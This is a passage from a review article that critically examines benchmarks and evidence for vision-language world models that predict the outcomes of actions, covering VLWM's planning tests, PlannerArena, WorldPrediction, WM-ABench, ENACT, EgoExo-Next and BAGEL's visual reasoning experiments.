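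Removing the state descriptions from the critic's input lowered its overall score from 96.9% to 88.1%. The drop was largest on EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection of unscripted first-person kitchen recordings that the critic had not trained on, where the score fell from 90.1% to 64.0%. Removing the interpretation of the goal lowered the overall score by only 0.6 points. These results look like good evidence that describing state changes helps the critic, especially on unfamiliar video.

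This result is weaker evidence for prediction than it looks, because the descriptions in this test came from captions of what actually happened, not from VLWM's predictions. The instructions to Llama-4 Maverick also suggested that a state description discuss whether the goal's final state had been reached and, if not, what was still required. A critic given "the dish is now ready to be served" can therefore locate the end of the plan without working out anything about the food. And if the researchers did not retrain the critic on the shorter input, part of the drop may come from the critic's unfamiliarity with it.

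### Matching recorded plans

Visual Planning for Assistance is a benchmark that gives a model the video so far and a goal in words, and asks for the next three or four steps. It uses two collections of instructional video. COIN has 11,827 videos of 180 tasks, and CrossTask has 2,750 videos of 18 tasks. Annotators labelled the steps in each with a fixed vocabulary, so a program can compare a predicted plan with the recorded one. There are three measures:

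- Whole-plan success is the share of plans in which every step matches the recording, in order.
- Mean accuracy is the share of positions at which the predicted step matches.
- Mean intersection over union ignores order. It divides the number of steps that appear in both plans by the number that appear in either.

If the recorded steps are "rinse, peel, slice" and the model predicts "peel, rinse, slice", the plan scores 0 for success, one third for accuracy and 1 for overlap.

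Meta's researchers fine-tuned VLWM on the training part of each collection. VidAssist, the strongest earlier system, uses a 70-billion-parameter language model. A simple baseline predicts the most common steps for the goal.

| Whole-plan success (%) | COIN, 3 steps | COIN, 4 steps | CrossTask, 3 steps | CrossTask, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLWM | 27.9 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 7.2 |
| VidAssist | 21.8 | 13.8 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
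| Most common steps for the goal | 10.9 | 9.1 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

VLWM is clearly ahead on COIN and about level on CrossTask. Across all three measures, it leads in 8 of 12 comparisons, 6 of them on COIN. Its mean accuracy on three-step COIN plans is 50.1%. If errors at each step were independent, only about 13% of plans would be entirely right, but the actual share is more than twice that. The model apparently tends to get either the whole procedure right or little of it, which would make sense if the main difficulty is recognising which version of a task the person is doing.

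These scores cover only the names of the actions, not the state changes that VLWM writes between them, so a plan could get a perfect score even if every predicted effect was wrong.

In a related task, procedure planning, the model also receives an image of the result. This makes the task easier, and its scores are not comparable with VLWM's, but it has been studied more and helps show what matching recorded plans rewards. *ViterbiPlanNet* (Seminara, Moltisanti and Furnari, 2026) describes a planner with about 6 million parameters, built around a table of how often each step follows another in the training videos. The planner reached 34.0% whole-plan success on three-step COIN plans, compared with 17.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, even though Gemini's prompt included the list of possible actions and some sample plans. The small planner surely encodes less about cooking or car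 repair than Gemini does, but it better captures the collection's vocabulary and usual order of steps, which whole-plan success rewards.

Seminara and colleagues also found that earlier papers on procedure planning had used different training and testing protocols, video features and versions of the metrics. They retrained most of the competing systems five times each under one protocol. One system scored 13.9 on COIN, with an uncertainty of 7.5 points either way. Differences of a point or two between papers, such as VLWM's lead on three-step CrossTask plans, may mean very little.

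*Contrastive Energy Fields for Inference-Time Procedure Planning in Instructional Videos* (Afham, Reich and colleagues, 2026) has the current best scores under that protocol. At three and four steps, its planner scores 34.1% and 24.3% on COIN, and 39.6% and 24.8% on CrossTask. The planner searches using a small network that predicts features, and keeps the sequence of action phrases whose predicted result is closest to the real final image.

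One of their comparisons is directly relevant to objective mismatch. When they trained the network only to predict the correct features, whole-plan success on three-step CrossTask plans was 13.7%. Success rose to 37.6% when they trained it to place its prediction for the right sequence closer to the real outcome than its predictions for wrong sequences. VLWM's critic also learns from comparisons. However, the search made Afham and colleagues' planner about a hundred times slower at six steps than a competitor that generates the sequence directly.

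### Which plans people preferred

Because the recorded plans are often incomplete, Meta's researchers also asked people to compare plans. In this test, PlannerArena, an annotator watches a video that stops just before the first labelled step, reads the goal, and chooses which of two plans they would rather follow. Five annotators judged 550 pairs from COIN, CrossTask and EgoExo4D, a collection of skilled activities. On a shared subset, three annotators agreed 72% of the time (a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

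The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. VLWM with search over 20 plans came first with 1261, followed by Llama-4 Maverick with 1099. The other VLWM entry scored 992, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 974, and the recorded plans scored 952. PerceptionLM-8B, the model VLWM started from, scored 721.

A difference of *d* Elo points corresponds to an expected win rate of

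*1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))*

VLWM's lead of 162 points over Llama-4 Maverick means annotators should prefer its plan about 72% of the time. That is impressive for a model with a fiftieth of the parameters, particularly since Llama-4 Maverick generated VLWM's training plans. But the researchers had fine-tuned VLWM and only prompted the other models. The lead also did not hold on CrossTask, where Llama-4 Maverick won 89.6% of its comparisons and VLWM won 70.6%. The six entries form 15 possible pairs, so each pair had only about 37 judgements, spread over three collections.

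The paper's abstract reports that search improves Elo by 27% over one-pass planning, a figure that comes from dividing 1261 by 992. This percentage depends on the arbitrary starting rating, because Elo has no natural zero. If every entry had started at 2000 instead of 1000, the same judgements would have given ratings of 2261 and 1992, an improvement of 13.5%. The 269-point gap would not have changed, and it corresponds to an expected win rate of about 82% for search over one-pass planning.

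The paper also gives conflicting descriptions of the baseline that search was compared with. A table labels the 992 entry "System-1*", the paper's name for one-pass planning, but the text describes it as VLWM with a critic that maximises cost, which means choosing the plan the critic rates worst. (The text and table also give different sizes for the critic, 8 billion and 1 billion parameters.) If the text is right, the 82% comes from comparing the plans the critic rated best with those it rated worst. That is useful evidence that the critic's ranking agrees with people's, but it doesn't show how much search improves on a single pass. An ordinary one-pass plan would probably fall between the two, so the real gain is probably smaller.

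The sample plans in the appendix match the description in the text. The plan with the highest cost for a Kerala fish curry includes the step "Add significance". But the highest-cost plan for replacing a SIM card is nearly right, omitting only the step of removing the old card. Plans with low costs also have faults. For a device called a tapping gun, the critic gave a very low cost of −7.58 to a plan that inserts a new head before removing the old one and ends by filling the gun with disposable scoops. The critic was trained on shuffled steps to help it catch such ordering mistakes.

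PlannerArena's results cast the most doubt on Visual Planning for Assistance, the benchmark in the previous table. On COIN and CrossTask, the two collections that benchmark uses as its standard, the recorded plans won only 43.6% and 42.2% of their comparisons. One recorded plan for building floating shelves tells the user to cut, assemble, sand, paint and then cut again before attaching the shelf. A model that writes a more sensible plan than this gets no credit for whole-plan success. On EgoExo4D, where the annotation is more careful, the recorded plans won 69.5% of their comparisons, second only to VLWM.

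Some of the preference may be due to wording. The recorded plans use terse labels such as "cut shelve", while the language models write full instructions, and a fluent plan is more pleasant to read whether or not it works. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so PlannerArena measures which plan looks better to a reader and doesn't test whether either would work for a user of camera glasses.

### Robot questions and overlapping words

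RoboVQA tests models with questions about videos of robots and people doing long tasks, such as what should happen next or whether a step succeeded. VLWM scored 74.2 on BLEU-1, and RoboBrain, a robotics model, scored 72.1. PerceptionLM-8B, the model from which VLWM was trained, scored 14.2.

BLEU-1 is roughly the share of words in the answer that also occur in the reference answer, with a penalty for answers that are too short. If the reference is "put the peach in the bowl", the answer "put the peach behind the bowl" shares five of its six words and scores 0.83, although a robot that followed it would fail. "Place the fruit into the bowl" is correct but scores 0.5. BLEU-4 also counts matching runs of up to four words, which lowers the scores of both the wrong answer and the correct paraphrase. VLWM leads RoboBrain by only half a point on BLEU-4, 55.6 to 55.1.

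Much of the jump from 14.2 to 74.2 may therefore come from learning the wording of RoboVQA's answers. VLWM can still produce the expected descriptions of robot activity with much less robot data than competing models, but the score doesn't measure how many of its answers would be good enough to act on.

### Text prediction in 2026

Newer work has moved away from word overlap. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that scoring plans by text matching rewards those that merely sound right. Asked to wash a mixed load of laundry, a model can write "collect the clothes, load the washer, start the cycle" without accounting for what is in the pockets or whether the colours will run. The paper's benchmark has 1,200 questions about first-person and robot videos. The questions cover whether an action is possible, what it changes, how steps depend on each other,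 and how to recover when something goes wrong.

GPT-6 Astra scored 43.0 overall and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 38.2. Questions about effects, which are multiple-choice and closest to what a world model predicts, were among the hardest for most models, and GPT-6 Astra scored 39.7 on them. Lu and colleagues' own Causal Planner, an 8-billion-parameter model, had the top score, with 45.3 both overall and on effects. Before they trained it, it scored 33.2 overall and 33.0 on effects.

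Causal Planner had an advantage because it trained on a million examples from the pipeline that produced the test. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the questions and the training explanations and supplied the reward for part of the training. Causal Planner's two-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is therefore little evidence of better physical understanding. Its 12-point gain over the model it started from is stronger evidence, and it also improved on three outside benchmarks that it had not been trained for. The benchmark shows most clearly that text models still often get the consequences of everyday actions wrong, even when they only have to choose an answer.

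One reason may be that the models rely too much on language. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Embodied Question Answering from Perception to Decision*, trained another 8-billion-parameter model on over four million questions about scenes, task progress and next actions. They observed that after ordinary supervised training, a model may give similar answers even when the images differ, because it has learned what usually comes next in a task and gives too little weight to what has already happened. They added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers that agree with the image. A wearable assistant needs the same correction so that it doesn't tell people to salt eggs they have already salted.

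Simulators avoid some of the trouble with recorded plans, because they can execute whatever the model proposes and check whether it works. Shi et al., in *World-Aware Planning Narratives Enhance Large Vision-Language Model Planner*, measured task success in EB-ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. Training Qwen2.5-VL to take account of objects' appearance, position and function raised its success rate by 60.7 percentage points. The training combined several components, so the gain can't be attributed to predicting the effects of actions.

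A simulator can also check predictions about actions that nobody recorded. ALFWorld describes a household entirely in text, and an agent finds and uses objects by typing commands. *MemWM* (2026) scores its text world model by comparing the state the model predicts with the text ALFWorld returns after executing the action. The model must track each object's location and condition, and predict whether the action is possible. There is no equivalent test of VLWM's predicted state changes. However, ALFWorld's precision depends on leaving out vision, so a model never has to work out from an image that a drawer is open.

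Learning to predict these states can improve an agent's actions, but the effect depends heavily on the training method. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) introduced a method in which a language model reasons about an action, predicts the next state and learns by reinforcement. In ALFWorld, the trained model described what the next state meant and left out details such as objects' ID numbers. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model. On tasks unlike those in training, the original model succeeded 15.6% of the time. The success rate rose to 31.8% after reinforcement learning on next states, but fell to 2.1% after supervised training on next states, which teaches a model to reproduce the exact text.

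These closed-loop results are better evidence than any of VLWM's tests that learning to predict in words can help an agent act. But the baseline model had no extra training, so the results don't show that training on prediction helps more than the same amount of training on acting. The collapse to 2.1% suggests that a model can become worse at using descriptions even as it gets better at reproducing them.

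Text prediction has gone furthest where the environment is already text. A terminal's output can be written down without losing any detail, unlike the position of a peach in a bowl. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a pair of models from Alibaba's Qwen team, was trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, websites, phones and other software. Given a command, the models predict the text the computer will return. For screens, they work from a written list of the elements on the page.

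For physical tasks, the best format seems to depend on how much the geometry matters. *VAGEN* trained VLM agents to state the current situation and predict the next one before acting, and compared different formats for writing these down. Natural language worked best for general tasks, but the agents needed a structured format for precise manipulation.

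## Multiple-choice tests of whether models connect actions with visible outcomes

Matching written plans against recorded ones doesn't test visible outcomes, and it favors models that output text. A multiple-choice test that uses images and clips avoids both problems, and any model that can rank four options can take it. *WorldPrediction* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test, built from recordings of cooking, furniture assembly, household repairs and health care. All five researchers also worked on VLWM.

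### The two WorldPrediction tasks

In the world modeling (WM) task, a model receives one frame from before an action, one from after it, and four clips that last ten seconds on average. It has to pick the clip whose action explains the change. In the procedural planning (PP) task, several actions separate the two frames. Each of the four options contains the same three to ten clips in a different order, and the model has to pick the right one. Guessing scores 25% on both tasks.

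The selection rule for WM uses a world model *W* as an estimate of the transition function. The answer is the candidate action *A* that makes the later state *s′* most probable:

*answer = argmax_A W(s′ | s, A)*

PP applies the same rule to a whole sequence, as if it were one long action.

A model can also find the answer without predicting anything. It has both frames, so it can work out what changed and look for a clip that fits. This is inverse dynamics, and Bayes' rule connects it to the selection rule:

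*P(A | s, s′) ∝ W(s′ | s, A) · P(A | s)*

If all four actions are equally likely beforehand, both routes lead to the same answer, but they need different abilities. Given a frame of a peach on a table and another of the peach in a bowl, a model can match the change to a clip of a hand putting fruit in a bowl without knowing where in the bowl a peach would settle. A planner can't do this because it has no frame from after the action.

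### Clips from other kitchens

If the frames and the correct clip came from the same recording, a model could find the answer by matching the backgrounds. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the correct clip with an "action equivalent", the same action filmed somewhere else or from a very different angle. In most of the five source collections, two clips count as equivalent if annotators gave them the same label. The three wrong clips in WM show other actions from the same video as the replacement, so the background doesn't reveal the answer. In PP, the wrong options are shuffled versions of the correct one.

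An example in the annotator instructions shows how fine the judgement can be. In the first frame, tongs hold a steak above a grill, and in the second the steak is on the grill. The candidate clips show someone flipping a steak, pouring sauce on one, placing one on a grill and seasoning a raw one. Flipping and placing both seem to fit, but the answer is flipping because the bone points towards the viewer in the first frame and away in the second.

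The replacement clips also limit what the test can measure. According to the instructions, the right clip may show milk going into one pot when the frames show water in another. A model therefore has to recognise the category of action, but it doesn't have to predict how full the pot will be. Apart from details like the steak bone, WorldPrediction mostly tests outcomes that a short sentence could describe, which suits models that work in words.

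### Why the human score is perfect

The paper reports perfect human accuracy on both tasks, but this follows from how the researchers chose the items. They started with 1,500 items per task, gave each to two annotators, and kept only those that both annotators answered correctly. That left 825 items for WM and 570 for PP.

The two annotators' agreement on the original WM items was 73%. If that figure is the share of identical answers, and the researchers dropped no items for other reasons at this stage, the annotators were both right on 55% of the items, gave the same wrong answer on 18%, and disagreed on 27%. At most one of them was right when they disagreed, so their average accuracy was between 55% and about 69%. The same calculation for PP gives 38% to 56%.

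Many of the discarded items were probably unanswerable, for example because a hand hid the object that changed. The filter is a sensible way to build a clean test, but it doesn't measure human ability. A new group of people would probably miss some of the remaining items, since on some of them both annotators must have guessed correctly.

### Scores on WorldPrediction

The 2025 baselines included four kinds of system:

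- VLMs received the frames and clips directly.
- Language models read captions of the frames and clips, which Qwen2.5-VL-72B had written, and chose an answer from the text alone.
- Video diffusion models started from the first frame and a caption of each action, and generated a video of the result. The answer was the action whose video ended closest to the real later frame.
- Small trained planners used features of the two frames to predict text features for a sequence of actions, then picked the candidate sequence closest to that prediction.

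| Best score in 2025 (%) | WM | PP |
|---|---|---|
| VLM | 57.0 (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) | 36.7 (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) |
| Language model reading captions | 55.6 (Gemini 2.0) | 38.1 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Video diffusion model | 30.5 (CogVideoX) | not tested |
| Trained planner | not tested | 36.8 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 |

Larger VLMs did much better on WM. InternVL2.5, for example, scored 30.2% with 26 billion parameters and 50.3% with 38 billion. The same increase raised its PP score by only about one point. Some of the smallest models scored below chance, partly because they often failed to name one of the four options.

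*Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* later reported that VLWM's critic reached 45.4% on PP. It too read captions from Qwen2.5-VL, and it had no training on the benchmark. However, it had been trained to reject shuffled plans, and every wrong option in PP is a shuffled plan.

*VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) reports what appears to be the highest published score on WM, 65.7%, for a Meta model with only 1.6 billion parameters. VL-JEPA trains on images and video paired with text, but it predicts the features of the text instead of its words. For WM, it encodes the two frames together, encodes each clip, and picks the clip whose features are closest to those of the frames. The final training stage, which used labelled data, raised the score only slightly, from 63.9%.

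Nobody seems to have published WorldPrediction scores for the frontier models of 2026, so the 57% for VLMs only reflects older models. Newer tests give a better idea of what current models can do.

### Whether the scores favour words over pixels

Chen and colleagues suggest that the video models scored low because generating pixels is a poor way to capture in detail how actions change states. With 825 items, chance can move a score by about three points either way, so I2VGenXL's 26.1% is indistinguishable from guessing and CogVideoX's 30.1% is only slightly better.

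But this was a weak test of video prediction. Both generators were early ones, and they received a VLM's caption of the action instead of the clip itself, so any mistake or omission in the caption affected the video. The scoring used only the final frame. If the camera drifted or the action finished too early in the generated video, that frame could be far from the real one even if the model had the effect right. One sampled video also shows only one of the futures that *W(s′ | s, A)* covers. Comparing learned features instead of pixels raised the scores by only about half a point. The paper acknowledges that comparing final frames is an ineffective way to choose.

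The video models also had a harder task, because they had to predict the result from the first frame and a description of the action, whereas the VLMs and language models had information about both frames and could work backwards from the change. A fair comparison would ask a language model to describe the result before it had any information about the later frame, then score its description against that frame. None of the baselines did this, so they don't compare written predictions with those of the video models.

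The baselines give some evidence of what captions leave out. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 57.0% on WM from the images, while Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only model of the same family and size, scored 48.5% from captions written by Qwen2.5-VL-72B. On PP the scores were 36.7% and 30.7%. If a caption of the steak omits the direction of the bone, no amount of reasoning can answer that question. But better reasoning can make up for some of the loss, since Gemini 2.0 scored 55.6% on WM from the same captions. Small models can even benefit from captions. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 49.1% with the large model's captions, compared with 45.5% for the VLM of the same size with the images.

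The trained planners' results are a stronger hint that perception was a bottleneck. With human-written captions, their scores on PP rose to as much as 70.6%. The best planner's ordinary score is a little uncertain, because the main table gives 34.4% but its results on the separate collections imply about 40% overall. The planners had apparently learned a good deal about the usual order of steps but couldn't reliably recognise the steps in the clips. Some of the gain may come from familiar wording, though, because human annotators also labelled the steps in the collections used to train the planners.

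### Separating perception from prediction

A model that picks the wrong outcome may have misread the scene, or read it correctly but failed to predict what would happen next. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025) tests the two abilities separately. Its benchmark, WM-ABench, has more than 100,000 questions from six simulators. The perception questions cover space, time, motion, quantity and visual properties such as colour. The prediction questions cover what follows from a physical event or an action, such as a collision, a push or a left turn. Some prediction questions combine several actions, in sequence or at the same time.

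The simulators can produce wrong options that a recording can't supply. Suppose a robot pushes a block to the left. The researchers either keep the starting state and simulate a different action, such as a push to the right, or keep the push and change the starting state. Both methods produce physically possible images that look much like the right answer. The wrong options made by changing the action are more relevant to planning.

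Qwen2-VL did best among the models that took the full test, averaging 67.7% on perception and 47.5% on prediction. Its prediction scores varied widely by action and simulator. In the ManiSkill simulator, it chose the right result of dropping an object 95.3% of the time and of lifting one 91.4% of the time, but its score for pushing was close to chance. In the Physion simulator, its score for dropping was only 59.2%. A general understanding of falling should produce more similar scores across simulators.

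Combining actions was harder. On navigation over several steps, the best model scored 43.8% and people scored 90.0%. When several objects collided, the scores were 40.2% and 84.0%. The human scores are based on majority votes of three people on 50 questions per task. They can reflect human mistakes, unlike WorldPrediction's perfect score.

Gao and colleagues also tested frontier models from early 2025 on 100 questions per task. The models scored 92–100% on comparing sizes, about the same as people. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 scored 81–85% on predicting the result of a movement in a driving simulator, compared with 60% for the older GPT-4o and 98% for people. With so few questions, each of these scores could be off by about eight points, but the improvement over GPT-4o is too large to be noise.

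To find out how much the models' poor perception affected their predictions, the researchers selected collision, sliding and dropping questions for which the models had answered all the relevant perception questions correctly. Accuracy barely changed. Across four models, the largest gain was 4.0 percentage points, and three did slightly worse on collisions. The researchers conclude that the models lack basic physical knowledge.

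This is compatible with the planners' large gain from human captions because the two tests need different knowledge. Knowing that the batter goes into the cake tin before the tin goes into the oven is enough to order those steps from their names, but names don't help much with predicting where a ball will go after a collision. Passing the perception questions also doesn't prove that a model sees the scene precisely. In the same study, models did well when two speeds or sizes were very different and badly when they were close. A model may therefore answer correctly that one ball is faster but misjudge its speed by enough to get the collision wrong. Some errors were stranger, such as a tendency to judge blue objects to be faster than green ones.

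Simulated images look somewhat different from the photographs that VLMs mostly learn from, so the researchers adapted real recordings for eight of the tasks, with about 50 questions each. The models again recognised colour and shape almost perfectly and tracked motion poorly. However, the samples were small, and the only prediction tasks they included were lifting and dropping.

### Putting images in order

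*ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) directly compares working forwards from actions with working backwards from images. Its 8,972 questions come from a simulated robot doing household tasks. Each action is written as a change in the scene, such as the robot's right hand starting to hold a drill. In the forward task, the model receives the first image and the actions in order, and must put the later images in order. In the inverse task, it receives the images in order and must put the actions in order.

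The table shows the share of neighbouring pairs that were consistent with each other. A program accepts any valid order.

| Correct neighbouring pairs (%) | 3 images | 6 images | 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, forward | 84.6 | 64.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5, inverse | 86.3 | 68.8 | 55.3 |
| People, forward | 93.6 | 93.9 | 95.1 |
| People, inverse | 92.1 | 94.3 | 96.3 |

The first image is already in place, so a sequence of three images has only two possible orders, while a sequence of ten has 362,880. People do almost as well on longer sequences, but GPT-5 does worse, and many models almost never get a whole sequence of eight or more images right.

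Nearly every model did better on the inverse task. Wang and colleagues attribute this to models being better at reasoning about the past in text than at simulating the future visually. Models may also benefit from clues to the order in the written actions themselves. A robot has to grasp a drill before it can put it down, and a model can infer that without looking at the images. The forward task doesn't require a model to imagine an unseen result, since it provides all the later images and the model only has to put them in order. Still, the gap suggests that WorldPrediction's WM scores may overstate how well the same models would predict forwards, because that test also allows them to work backwards.

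GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the viewpoint or lens was unlike human vision, and models handled right-hand actions better than left-hand ones. Both weaknesses could matter for a robot with cameras on its wrists and two identical arms.

### Choosing the true future

In newer tests, the model has to recognise a future it hasn't seen. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) uses a simulator of block towers, some stable and some not. A model receives the first eight frames of a video and chooses the last eight from four options. One wrong option is the correct ending played backwards. It contains the same frames as the right answer, so the model has to work out which way the blocks are moving.

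*DynaPix* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can pick the frame that shows an exact moment. Its videos show simulated objects that move and collide, and the wrong options are mostly frames from other moments in the same scene. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 64.7% when asked for the frame right after the next collision, but only 27.3% when asked for the scene one or two seconds later. That 27.3% was the highest score of any model, and it is close to the 25% expected by chance. People scored 83.3% on these timed questions, though the human study had only 59 questions across all question types.

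The collision scores may overstate the models' ability. VLM2Vec, which only compares features and doesn't predict anything, scored 71.1%, higher than both Qwen3-VL-8B and people, who scored 58.3%. Evidently, some of the answers can be guessed from appearance. The timed questions don't have this weakness, because no feature-matching model did much better than chance on them.

DynaPix also has a harder version in which the model must find the true future among 10,000 frames. An 8-billion-parameter model that directly matched features ranked the right frame first 13.3% of the time. When Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned in words about what would happen and a second model matched the text to the frames, the figure fell to 2.1%. The second model may account for some of the difference, but a sentence such as "the red ball hits the cube and stops" could also fit hundreds of frames, which would make the right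 one hard to identify. Training the feature-matching model on similar scenes raised its score to 49%, so much of its difficulty came from a lack of such training. Nguyen and colleagues tested only open models, and the objects in their scenes move without any action by an agent.

*EgoExo-Next* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) is the strongest test of this kind on real recordings. It has 2,503 questions from six sets of videos, about half of them outdoors. A model receives several frames from an action in progress and chooses the next state from four images of the same action. One task uses only first-person images, and another uses only third-person images. In a third, the model matches the two views of a single moment. In the hardest, it receives first-person frames and chooses the third-person image of the next state.

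The wrong images can come from earlier or later in the action. In a quarter of the questions, all four options show the future and the correct one is the earliest, so a model can't succeed just by choosing the only future frame or the latest one. Two feature-matching methods that chose the frame most like the last observation also did poorly, scoring about 26.5%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average over the four tasks, 43.8%, just ahead of GPT-5.2 with 43.2%. People scored 98.6%, although, as with WorldPrediction, reviewers had revised or removed questions whose answers they couldn't reliably identify. The cost of running OpenAI's GPT-6 meant that it took only the hardest task, where it did far better than the others:

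| Hardest task: first-person frames, third-person options (%) | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 62.2 | 58.1 |
| Best other model | 32.9 | 34.3 |
| People | 97.1 | 96.9 |

GPT-6 averages about 60% on this task, which is higher than any other model's average on any of the four tasks. The 43.8% figure therefore no longer reflects how well the best models perform, and GPT-6 would probably beat it on the easier tasks too. People still score more than 30 points higher than GPT-6.

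Li and colleagues tested five of the other models with parts of the input removed or shuffled. Without the observed frames, the models scored 26.3%, so the four options alone give almost no clue to the answer. On the three tasks that ask for the next state, they scored 40.6% with the full sequence, 35.6% with only the last frame and 31.7% with the frames in random order. With only the last frame, they kept about two thirds of their advantage over guessing, which suggests that they get little information from the motion.

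EgoExo-Next's definition of the right answer is slightly artificial, because the time between frames varies and the correct image is whichever option shows the soonest future frame. If a hand is reaching for a peach and the options show it touching the peach and lifting it, a model that picks the lift has chosen a real future but gets no credit. The test therefore measures how precisely a model can place an image within an action, as well as whether it can predict what comes next. All the options come from the action the person actually took, so GPT-6's large lead doesn't show whether it could compare a firm grip with a loose one before the hand closes. WM-ABench would require that kind of comparison because it includes options from other actions.

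## Controlled experiments on written and visual predictions

GPT-6 and the models it beat on EgoExo-Next differ in size, training data and design, so their scores don't show why GPT-6 did better. A controlled experiment keeps most of these things fixed. Researchers start from one model, or one set of simulated videos, and change what the model predicts or what it trains on.

### BAGEL in three formats

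*Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* follows its formal argument for visual states with a test on BAGEL, an open 7-billion-parameter model that generates both text and images. Wu and colleagues trained copies of BAGEL on worked solutions in each of the paper's three formats: text reasoning without explicit states, text reasoning with the state written after each step as coordinates or a grid of symbols, and text reasoning with generated images.

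In the paper-folding task, for example, the model receives pictures of a sheet being folded up to four times and punched with holes, and must count the holes in the opened sheet. After each unfolding, the written format gives one grid for the squares the paper covers and another for the shapes of the holes, while the image format shows the partly opened sheet.

Paper folding is one of seven tasks in VisWorld-Eval, which the researchers released in January 2026. In the others, the model follows instructions to rearrange coloured objects, predicts which hole a bouncing ball will enter, works out how a stack of cubes looks from an unseen side, locates things in a room from several photographs, finds a way through a maze, or solves Sokoban puzzles with one box. Each task has between 2,000 and 10,700 training examples, and most have about 500 test questions.

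The scores below come from the project page. None of the models in the third column had special training for the tasks.

| Accuracy (%) | BAGEL before training | BAGEL trained with images | Best other model | Did images beat the text formats? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper folding | 11.2 | 39.2 | 27.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) | Yes |
| Rearranging objects | 31.6 | 66.6 | 75.4 (Gemini 3 Flash) | Yes |
| Bouncing ball | 19.4 | 57.6 | 55.3 (Gemini 3 Flash) | Yes |
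| Cube stacks | 26.8 | 76.8 | 53.3 (Gemini 3 Pro) | Yes |
| Photographs of rooms | 27.2 | 38.4 | 49.6 (Gemini 3 Pro) | On two of six question types |
| Maze | 0.0 | 70.6 | 83.9 (Seed 1.8) | No |
| Sokoban | 0.2 | 39.3 | 99.3 (Gemini 3 Flash) | No |

Only the comparison between formats measures the benefit of images, because the jump from the first column to the second includes everything BAGEL learned from the worked solutions. In the photograph task, images raised the overall score from 34.8% to 38.4%, a difference that could be due to chance with 522 questions. But accuracy rose from 46.5% to 60.9% on questions about where an object lies relative to the camera, and from 37.3% to 54.4% on questions about where a region lies. On the other four question types, the version with images did slightly worse. Wu and colleagues attribute this to BAGEL's weak spatial ability and the poor quality of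 the images it draws.

The experiment compares images with written states on fewer tasks than the table suggests. The researchers left out the written format for rearranging objects and for the bouncing ball because models have trouble reading exact coordinates off a picture and doing arithmetic without tools. They also left it out for the photographs because a few sentences can't fully describe a new view of a room. On those three tasks, the experiment shows only that images beat reasoning with no explicit state. Images beat written states on paper folding and cube stacks.

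The results on those two tasks are fairly convincing. On paper folding, the image version matched the written version with less than a quarter of the training examples. On cube stacks, more than half of the generated views had the right shape, while the written views were almost never right, even though about half of the questions only required a mirror image of a view the model already had. The scoring was probably harsher on text, because a program compared the written grids symbol by symbol, while Gemini 3 Pro judged the images. The image version also stayed about ten points ahead on stacks larger than any in training.

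BAGEL might have done badly with text because its training for image generation had weakened its language skills. To check, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a VLM built on the same language model, on the text formats for three of the tasks. It did about as well as BAGEL did with text and worse than BAGEL did with images. Reinforcement learning then improved results in all the formats but did not close the gap between text and images.

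### A maze position inside the network

Images didn't help on mazes or Sokoban, where a few coordinates are enough to describe the state. In the maze, the version that left out even the coordinates did slightly better than the others.

Wu and colleagues suspected that this version tracked its position internally, even though its training text had placeholders instead of coordinates. They recorded the network's internal activity at each placeholder and trained a small second network, called a probe, to predict the true position from it. The mazes had five rows and five columns, so guessing each coordinate would succeed 20% of the time. A version of BAGEL with random weights gave the probe no useful information. The probe did better with ordinary BAGEL, and was almost always right once BAGEL had been trained on the maze solutions. The position information was clearest in the middle layers.

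This is good evidence that the network represents its position, but not that it uses that position to choose the next move. To test that, someone could alter the internal position and check whether the next move changes to match. Wu and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, and they probed only the maze. Their explanation would be stronger if a similar probe failed to find the holes in the folded paper.

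### Answering questions about the future

A robot planner may need only answers to specific questions about the future, rather than a predicted image or a full description. In *Semantic World Models*, Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a model that receives a camera image, a sequence of motor commands and a question such as "Is the red star touching the blue cube?" The model predicts the answer for the moment after the robot has carried out the commands, up to two seconds ahead.

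The researchers started from PaliGemma, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, and added a layer that converts each motor command into the same kind of input as a word. A simulator supplied the correct answers for training, since it records where every block is. Even when trained only on clumsy runs, the model correctly answered 86.0% of questions about expert runs in the block-pushing simulator, compared with 91.3% after training on expert runs and 92.9% after training on an even mixture of the two.

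To plan, the user chooses questions *Qᵢ*, the desired answers *Aᵢ* and weights *Wᵢ*. The score of a command sequence *a* in the situation *S* is

*V(S, a) = Σ Wᵢ · p(Aᵢ | S, a, Qᵢ)*

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the desired answer. To push two blocks together, Berg and colleagues gave a weight of 0.8 to "Are they touching?" and 0.2 to "Are they closer together?" Suppose that for one sequence the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 for touching and 0.9 for closer. The score is 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26. A second sequence with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95 scores 0.67, so the planner prefers it. The second question helps when no candidate reaches the other block yet, because it still separates pushes in the right direction from pushes in the wrong one.

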